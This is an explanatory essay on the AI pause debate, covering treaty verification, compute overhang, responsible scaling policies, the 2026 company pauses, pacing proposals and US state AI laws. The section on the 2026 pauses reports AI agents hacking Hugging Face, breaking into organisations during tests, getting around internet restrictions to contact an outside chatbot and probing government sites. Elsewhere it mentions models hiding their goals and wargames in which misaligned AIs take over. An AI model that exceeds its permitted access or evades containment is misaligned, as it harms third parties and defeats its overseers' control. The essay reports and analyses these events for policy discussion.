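In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's researchers conceded that their example treaty would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that its inspections could leak sensitive information. They thought a race to superintelligence would be worse. In the published version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledged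 that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

The case for verification starts with hardware, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and governments can count and track chips more easily than ideas. The UN's scientific advisory board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), proposed controlling where AI hardware goes, changing its design so that it can help with monitoring, or both. For instance, a chip could use a secret key to prove roughly where it is, without a visit from inspectors. Someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, which is one reason to attach separate monitoring devices as well. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlined workable approaches but expected severe political trouble over AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

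Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, which governments could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. To study how a country might cheat, his team imagined China's government hiding a cluster of smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station and calculated how fast its research would go. They found that the hidden project would be too slow to overtake the open projects within a few years, though it could become dangerous over decades.

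Some people doubt this because they think a small secret project could leap ahead. Kokotajlo answers that they should be even more alarmed by the situation without a treaty, because if a tiny share of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months.

A better objection is that somebody might discover a method that needs far less hardware. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* thought researchers would probably find one, and complained that the plan does nothing to stop them. MIRI's agreement would in theory close this gap by restricting research too, but inspectors would then have to police what scientists work on. Naam thinks even Plan A's controls violate the spirit of the US constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how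 governments would see each other's computing power, but not how they would decide what to allow.

Governments would also have to sign. Leicht thinks the industry could move to a single country that refused, and that Washington cannot get every country to join. Kokotajlo's team put the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%. There is little evidence to settle who is right about the politics, but engineers could test the verification methods now. A team with a real data centre could try to hide a training run from inspectors equipped with the proposed tools. If the team repeatedly failed, that would resolve much of the technical doubt.

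### Stopping alone

Few pause advocates want one country to stop permanently on its own. Da Rui and Fournes agree with their critics that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer". Holden Karnofsky, who promoted responsible scaling policies and later joined Anthropic, wrote in October 2023 that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately, but that he was less sure a partial pause would be good.

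The remaining dispute is about what one country should do before the others agree. Leicht was responding to a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres in the United States and restrict chip exports. He expects that if it passed, money, talent and computing power would eventually move to another country, where democratic voters might have no influence over them. Several private companies now compete at the frontier and democracies control most of the supply chain, and he does not want to lose those advantages. He also predicts that politicians facing an election would pass the domestic halt, claim a victory and leave the difficult treaty for later.

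Kokotajlo doubts that an American slowdown would help China much, because he thinks Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones and would slow down too. They copy public ideas, learn others through leaks, and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). He also assumes that Chinese spies have deeply penetrated the American companies, though he admits there is little public information about this. He now thinks Plan A should perhaps have started with American regulation and turned to a deal only if China raced ahead.

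This argument works better for a slowdown than for a long halt, because Chinese companies would eventually have to come up with their own ideas and would have nobody to race against. It would be useful to know how quickly Chinese companies match American advances when American labs publish less. If the gap stayed the same, they would seem to need less help than Kokotajlo supposes, although leaks could also explain it.

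Which developer is ahead matters less to someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectation that any superintelligence would be fatal. To them, a less careful developer's lead matters mainly because it might bring the disaster sooner. Leicht's worry about who is ahead makes most sense if careful developers have a reasonable chance of making AI safe.

### Stored-up computing power

In 2023, critics of a pause feared a large jump known as a compute overhang. Tom Davidson estimated its size in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Plan A is vulnerable to an overhang because it restrains software improvements while letting companies build more data centres. By Davidson's reading of the plan, total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times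 faster. If the deal collapsed, an explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 and roughly 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some things take time however many chips a company has. If an experiment takes a week to give results, nobody can learn from it on the first day. Shrinking a year of research into a day would mean avoiding almost every such delay at once. *Plan A by AI 2040* also doubts that the speed of the intelligence explosion is a major cause of the risk.

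Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The United States might also put its new data centres in Mongolia while China put its own in Canada, so that either government could destroy the other's machines with less risk of starting a war. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here stop a government from punishing the other for cheating, because it would lose its own data centres in return.

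How much it matters if a pause leads to a faster intelligence explosion depends on how bad things would be without the pause. Davidson notes that if extinction is already 99% likely, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse, but at 10% it could make them much worse. The kind of pause matters too. Yudkowsky's worldwide shutdown would store up much less potential for rapid progress than a plan that keeps building hardware. Davidson would begin by freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly, because it is easier to add data centres later than to persuade people to destroy them. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* welcomes work on a version of Plan A that limits computing power. The drawback of limiting hardware while software advances is that secret projects can steal software more easily than they can obtain chips.

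The objection is therefore strongest against a short pause that leaves chip factories running, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter. Companies could measure part of the danger by giving similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing how quickly each team improves its models. If extra chips made little difference, Davidson's figures would be far too high.

### Now or at a trigger

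Holly Elmore wants companies to prove that their systems are safe, which in practice means stopping now, because none of them can. Kokotajlo adds to the 2023 case for a conditional pause by arguing that AI at the level of top human experts may be weak enough to control with fairly ordinary methods, yet useful enough to transform the economy. Plan A therefore aims to reach that level in the mid-2030s and stop there until alignment is solved.

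He objects to an immediate shutdown mainly because he expects any such agreement to collapse eventually, after which companies would race again. He also worries that a secret project could catch up with legal projects that had stopped completely. If a shutdown turned out to be easier to agree on and more stable, he might support it instead.

Soares, a leading supporter of a full stop, and Greenblatt, a researcher who had recommended working through the companies, were both prepared to see governments try the same treaty, Plan A. In remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Soares called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, though he would still rather have a shutdown. He thought trying it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to shut AI development down. Greenblatt called it the best plan anyone had written up and worth pushing for, though unlikely to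 happen.

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Leaders often turned against AI after a shocking incident, but usually too late. About ten games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and these went better on average. But in roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without being able to see what companies used it for. Researchers made little progress on alignment for several years, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. The games can't establish what real governments would do, but they illustrate one way a pause could be wasted.

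Waiting for a trigger only helps if people stop when it comes. Buterin suggested that the two sides agree in advance on signs of serious trouble, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept because they expect none of it to happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory but asked who would make such an agreement and honour it, since people have often rushed past supposed red lines. Companies' records of keeping their own promises offer some evidence. The case for waiting would become much stronger if a government or a leading company stopped at a trigger it had set years earlier and lost a lot of money by doing so.

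### A toy calculation

A simple calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most to someone choosing a strategy. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Modest steps have a 60% chance of succeeding, and success would cut the risk by a tenth, to 27%, so on average they reduce it by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points. A halt would cut the risk to 5%, a reduction of 25 points. It would match the modest steps if it had a 1.8 ÷ 25 = 7.2% chance of happening.

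| Risk at the start | Cut from modest steps, if they succeed | Average saving from modest steps | Saving from a halt, if it happens | Chance the halt needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | a tenth | 1.8 points | 25 points | 7.2% |
| 90% | a tenth | 5.4 points | 85 points | about 6.4% |
| 90% | a hundredth | 0.54 points | 85 points | about 0.6% |
| 30% | nine-tenths | 16.2 points | 25 points | about 65% |

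Tripling the risk hardly changes the break-even chance, because both strategies then have more risk to remove. If *R* is the risk at the start, *c* the share of it that modest steps remove and *s* their chance of success, a halt needs a success chance of *s* × *c* × *R* ÷ (*R* − 5%) to break even. When *R* is much larger than 5%, *R* nearly cancels out, leaving about *s* × *c*. How much someone expects from modest steps can therefore matter more than how high they think the risk is. Two people who both put the risk at 90% could sensibly choose different camps if one thinks audits would remove a tenth of it and the other thinks a hundredth. In the last row, which uses Christiano's tenfold cut, a halt would need a better than even chance of success.

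The result also depends on what a halt achieves. Kokotajlo estimates that a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe would remain even under Plan A. If so, the break-even in the 30% example rises to 12%, well within his range of 5% to 20% for the chance of such a deal. The choice of where to work should depend on how much one more person would change each strategy's chances, which may be very little in both cases.

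People can pursue both strategies at once, so each one's effect on the other also matters. Suppose, in the 30% example, that pause campaigning annoyed politicians and cut the chance of modest steps from 60% to 50%. That would reduce the expected benefit by 0.3 points. The campaign would offset this loss if it raised the chance of a halt by 1.2 percentage points, ignoring the cases in which both succeed. If it instead made modest laws look reasonable and raised their chance to 70%, it would add 0.3 points to the expected benefit even if no halt ever came. Modest laws could also make a halt more likely by creating the inspectors it would need, or less likely by convincing politicians that they had already dealt with the problem.

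## Can companies' own promises replace an outside halt?

Christiano estimated that a very good responsible scaling policy could cut the risk tenfold. His estimate depended on companies keeping their promises when doing so became expensive. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise that had made the policy look like a pause. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training anyway.

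### How a policy is meant to stop a company

A responsible scaling policy is a conditional pause that a company imposes on itself. The company names a danger threshold, an ability that would make a model too risky to handle with its current protections. In one example suggested in 2023 by METR, which helped invent these policies, a model would cross the threshold if its guidance let most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon as well as trained specialists could without AI.

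The company then tests its models for that ability as it develops them. If a model has it, the company must have safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model. If the safeguards are missing, the company stops developing or releasing stronger models until it has them. The prospect of stopping is supposed to make the company prepare the safeguards early enough that it never has to stop.

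Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

### The quarrel of 2023

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger argued that people who wanted a pause should campaign for responsible scaling policies. He was a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, and he had earlier worked at MIRI. He welcomed the public support that pause advocates were building but thought that "pause" did not describe any particular policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and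 could ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. He thought that even people who wanted a full stop would do best to push for thresholds that were almost impossible to meet.

Hubinger expected the policies to become law in stages. Companies would adopt them first, because the strictest rules applied only to future models and people give up future profits more readily than present ones. Governments would then compel the holdouts, which is easier once most of an industry has agreed. He thought engineers could reliably test what a model was able to do, but that nobody yet knew how to test whether it would choose to do harm. He wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for that second test, which researchers would fill once they could understand a model's inner workings. If they had not done so by the time models might be able to take over, companies would have to stop scaling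 until they did.

Simeon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, replied that the policies skipped the first step of risk management, deciding how much risk is acceptable. Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, pointed out that American regulators require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic had only called it "unlikely" that a model needing ASL-3 could survive by copying itself, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that such a model would cause extinction, and some answers were as high as 5%. The poll was informal, but a company that has published no estimate of its own has little basis for disputing the answers.

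He also thought the bioweapon threshold was arbitrary. If it was too dangerous for most life sciences graduates to match the specialists, he asked, would it be acceptable for 10% to do so? *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, also recommended risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

Campos objected most strongly to what he called the white knight clause. METR had suggested that a company might keep scaling past its own limit if it believed less careful rivals were a greater danger, provided it told its board, staff and government. Campos thought this destroyed the commitment, because every company considers itself one of the good ones. He wanted to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and have independent experts estimate the remaining risk. He also suggested that each lab promise to follow stricter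 rules if all the other large labs did. Stop the AI Race later based its main demand on the same kind of promise.

Karnofsky had spent months promoting the policies, although he would have chosen a worldwide pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that his ideal pause, backed by regulation, would also cover chip production and research into better algorithms, and might last for decades with small steps forward along the way. He feared that campaigners would get something much weaker. He guessed that an American law freezing training at the current level would probably be good if it had broad public support, even before other countries joined. He thought a pause by executive order that the next president would cancel would be bad, because companies might then race harder than before.

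Karnofsky saw company policies as a compromise that people who doubted the danger could accept, since the policies would never restrict them if their doubts were right. He also wrote that the policies were not enough without regulation. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her, and one commenter asked how much this explained his preference. Another thought he was compromising too early, because surveys suggested the public would support a strictly enforced global pause.

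Hubinger agreed with Campos that the existing policies were insufficient. He focused on whether weak rules now would make strong rules easier to pass later, and he expected plenty of opportunities to improve them as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there would be too little time. He asked for an example of any industry that had made such commitments much stricter within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes to do so.

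### What became of the promises

Some of what Hubinger predicted happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies, and California, New York and the EU began to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including filters for weapons-related content. Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January, thinks it would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without the policy. He is judging his own project, but his explanation is plausible. The filters affected many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them all a reason to cooperate.

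The next step in Hubinger's plan did not happen. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

Testing also proved harder than Hubinger had hoped. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing did not show the risk was high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that companies have stronger models by the time the results arrive. Anthropic's own staff were left unsure whether a model had crossed the thresholds that were supposed to alert governments.

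The higher safety levels caused the most trouble. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building models that would need them within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers at that point, and he saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model needed the higher levels could therefore do the company enormous damage. He felt great pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he does not think his colleagues ever made an unreasonable decision because of it. This is a strong argument for an outside judge, because a company has a reason to avoid findings that would damage it.

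On 24 February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own models' risk acceptably low regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It now publishes the steps it will take on its own separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. The company will grade its own progress on those goals.

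Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The company will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

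Suppose two companies have adopted these rules and are level with each other, and neither can show that its model is safe. The first promise does not apply because neither has a lead, and the second does not apply because neither can point to a safe rival. The rules would therefore not stop either company. Pause advocates worry most about this situation, a close race between unsafe models.

Karnofsky argued that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That impression was hard to avoid, since Hubinger had called the policies "pauses done right" and Anthropic had in 2024 described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

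Campos was closer to the truth about what companies would do without government intervention. A commenter reviewing Hubinger's post in early 2025 concluded that voluntary policies were not pauses done right, but that policies enforced through international regulation might be. Campos was less accurate about what companies would tell policymakers. He expected them to give the impression that safety and progress were not in conflict, but Anthropic now says openly that it cannot keep the risk low on its own, which gives governments more reason to act.

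### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and affected training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

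OpenAI announced another pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would suspend other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites.

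Unlike the pauses that the policies had described, these were responses to accidents rather than to tests of a stated threshold, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. They do show that a leading company will temporarily stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But a few weeks' pause after an accident does not disprove Karnofsky's claim in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Such pauses also would not help against the failure that Soares fears most, in which a model hides its goals and gives nobody a reason to stop.

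### "Pacing the frontier"

The word "pacing" spread in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", a petition by AI company employees that did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

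He gave two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026): AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, stronger agents with the wrong goals could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to work on alignment.

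Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check its training and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while still restricting China's access to advanced chips. Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting training.

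The plan is consistent with Anthropic's policy change in February. The company had refused to promise to slow down alone because others would overtake it, and Amodei was now asking them to slow down too.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from release. Withholding them would do little to address fears of an accident inside a lab. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

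The third step cannot begin without the US and Chinese governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has long studied technology executives' public writings, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that froze the companies' relative positions would suit the leader, so its rivals and the public have reason to want someone else to set the limits. That doesn't make the proposal insincere. The employee petition is less open to this objection because it asked governments to act.

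On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors resemble Amodei's first step, but none of the three measures limits how fast a company may improve its models.

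In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them. He wrote that the danger depended partly on whether developers were "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looked wrong. Pause advocates have little faith that developers will do this voluntarily, and want governments to require it.

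### Whether pacing satisfies anyone who wants a pause

Amodei's plan would let companies keep training stronger models, so it falls short of the treaty PauseAI wants, and further short of Stop AI's permanent ban. In September, five days after his essay, Stop the AI Race held a protest calling for a global treaty. In November, the Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic for racing towards recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had given as a reason to slow down.

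Amodei would also only slow the training and research that MIRI's example treaty restricts. His "extra year or two" is far shorter than the thirty years that Yudkowsky thought the safety work could easily take. Pacing would postpone the disaster only slightly if Yudkowsky is right, but the extra time might help a great deal if alignment is going about as well as Belrose believes.

Incrementalists have more reason to welcome the plan. Greenblatt's estimates imply that a few years of government-backed safety work would remove a large share of the risk. Embedding evaluators would also give outsiders more access, for longer, than METR's predecessor had to GPT-4, but the evaluators would have no power to stop a training run. Some incrementalists were not content with promises. In November, the Alliance for Secure AI helped to sue five companies, four of which had signed the accord.

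Stop the AI Race's demand for conditional promises comes closest to something the companies have already done. Altman soon matched Amodei's promise on evaluators, so rivals can sometimes match each other's commitments, but neither has offered to stop if the other does.

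## Do modest laws lead towards a halt or away from it?

The companies' promises have not held up well, so both camps want governments to set rules that companies cannot rewrite. They disagree about whether passing a small law makes a bigger one more or less likely.

Incrementalists tend to think small laws build on each other. If a law makes companies report accidents, some agency has to hire people who can understand the reports, and the next legislature has definitions and case histories to work from. A government starting from nothing might take years to produce the inspectors a treaty would need.

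Pause advocates often suspect that modest laws lead away from a halt. Legislators have limited time for any subject, and once they have passed an AI safety law, they can tell voters that they have dealt with AI safety. Companies can point to the same law whenever anyone asks for more regulation.

If the incrementalists are right, we should see later laws go further than earlier ones, and the people who passed the earlier ones keep asking for more. If the pause advocates are right, we should see the laws settle at a level the industry can tolerate. Laws passed by American states since 2024 provide a test.

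### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. PauseAI wanted to ban training altogether at a tenth of that computation.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to protect their models from theft, to be able to shut them down promptly, even during training, and to write a safety plan describing when they would do so. They could not release a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve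 updates to the size threshold.

The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the law, and could seek fines when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public. The fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

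The bill contained several parts of a conditional pause: a trigger (unreasonable risk), a consequence (no release) and an enforcer outside the company. But the developer made the first judgement about the risk, and the bill set no limit on how powerful a model could become.

Supporters thought the bill required very little. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, noted that developers already owed the public reasonable care under ordinary liability law, so the bill mostly spelled out how to meet an existing duty. Most developers had also voluntarily made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Opponents argued that the bill rested on alarmist fantasies, would weaken Californian companies and would devastate open models, which anyone can download and modify.

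In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander told the supporters' side of the fight, relying mostly on anonymous sources. The bill's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security Project Action, which had no particular interest in extinction risk and wanted a public computing cluster for academics. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came round after legislators adopted its suggestions. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Both chambers passed it in August 2024 by about three to one.

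Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored where models were used. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". Pause advocates make the same complaint about modest laws, but Newsom used it to reject the strictest AI safety bill that any American legislature had passed.

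Alexander thought the explanation was dishonest, since opponents had demanded that the bill leave small developers alone. He suspected that donors had influenced Newsom, particularly the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a 2021 recall campaign. This is plausible, but Alexander had no direct evidence that anything had changed Newsom's mind.

He also looked at share prices. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so if investors had expected it to devastate the industry, AI shares should have jumped after the veto. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the wider market. The share prices of four giant companies reveal little about how the bill would have affected start-ups, but the result suggests that the opposition was out of proportion to the cost.

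### Two lessons from one veto

Many pause advocates concluded that asking for little had not softened the companies' opposition. They asked what useful safety law the companies would ever accept if they fought a bill this mild. Alexander, who was not a campaigner, had begun to respect the socialist saying "That already was the compromise." Some supporters warned the industry that its next opponents would be less friendly. Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours asked whether people worried about extinction should now join unions, actors and AI ethics groups behind one much broader bill.

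In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, suggested splitting it into separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. He predicted that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. Many incrementalists chose transparency, because companies find it awkward to argue against publishing their own safety plans. Alexander had doubted that this could work, and asked whether there was really a hidden group of opponents who would accept a slightly weaker bill.

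A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower bill, and in 2026 OpenAI endorsed a state law that went further than the one he signed. The incrementalists were right that a smaller request would succeed. But the narrower bill won people over by dropping the rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, so the pause advocates were partly right too. The industry fought much harder against a law that could stop a product than against one that made companies describe it.

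### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for a report on how to regulate frontier AI. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented Senator Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, as a response to that report. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as a shift from liability to transparency. Wiener's office advertised that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

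| Law | Fate | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Every year from 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Enacted December 2025, then amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Removed during negotiations |
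| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Much the same as SB 53 | Every year from 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute welcomed SB 53. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025), its head of US policy applauded Newsom for signing "vital legislation". At least one organisation that wants a halt therefore did not see a small law as an obstacle to one.

Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The law holds companies to their own commitments, but the state has no systematic way to check that they comply and depends on journalists and whistleblowers. A company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk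 it finds in a model already on sale. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Three months after Americans for Responsible Innovation made this point, Anthropic replaced the policy that had committed it to pause.

The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger than the final law. Like SB 1047, it required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. When Newsom signed SB 53, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, cited it as proof that such safeguards were "both necessary and possible", in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025). The act became law that December, but negotiators had quietly removed the audit requirement after months of industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human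 Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The amended act follows SB 53's template. California's precedent may have helped New York pass a law, but it also gave the industry a weaker template to bargain towards.

Illinois then moved the other way with SB 315, which copies most of the California and New York rules but was the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. MLex's *Illinois Democrat celebrates passage of state AI safety bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois House passed it unanimously, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that OpenAI endorsed it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it because nobody had yet written the auditing standards the bill relied on. That worry is fair, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort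 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits do not begin until January 2028.

Both camps can find support for their predictions in Illinois. Two years after the veto, Illinois recovered one of the lost parts of SB 1047, its audits, with support from a company that had fought SB 1047. But California's auditors would have started two years sooner and tested companies against duties fixed by the state, while the Illinois auditors will test whether companies follow their own plans. SB 315 also stops local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a modest state law has closed off stricter rules in Chicago.

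The sponsors do not appear to think the problem is solved. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release Astra, five lawmakers behind the three state laws called on frontier companies to immediately negotiate an agreement on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes, Wiener and two colleagues from Illinois wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted it to last until safety progress had demonstrably overtaken capabilities progress, which is close to a conditional pause.

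This is the best evidence so far that modest laws can lead towards a halt, though it has limits. These five were already among the most worried legislators in the country. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Senator Scott Wiener's office, 2026), they were reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and to Astra's cyber abilities, rather than to anything they had learned through their own laws. They also addressed the companies instead of proposing another bill, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. An optimist about small laws would add that companies had reason to listen to these legislators because they had already passed laws.

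### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state ones. If Congress pre-empted the state laws with a weak federal law, modest legislation really would block anything stronger. Both camps therefore had a reason to oppose weak pre-emption.

In 2025, a provision in President Trump's budget bill would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations against it and worked with Encode to track senators' votes. Americans for Responsible Innovation collected over 25,000 petitions in two weeks. On the EA Forum, *Urgent Americans Call Your Senators and Tell Them You Oppose* asked readers to spend five minutes contacting their senators. It argued that a ban on state laws might be acceptable if Congress meant to regulate AI itself, but Congress had shown little sign of that.

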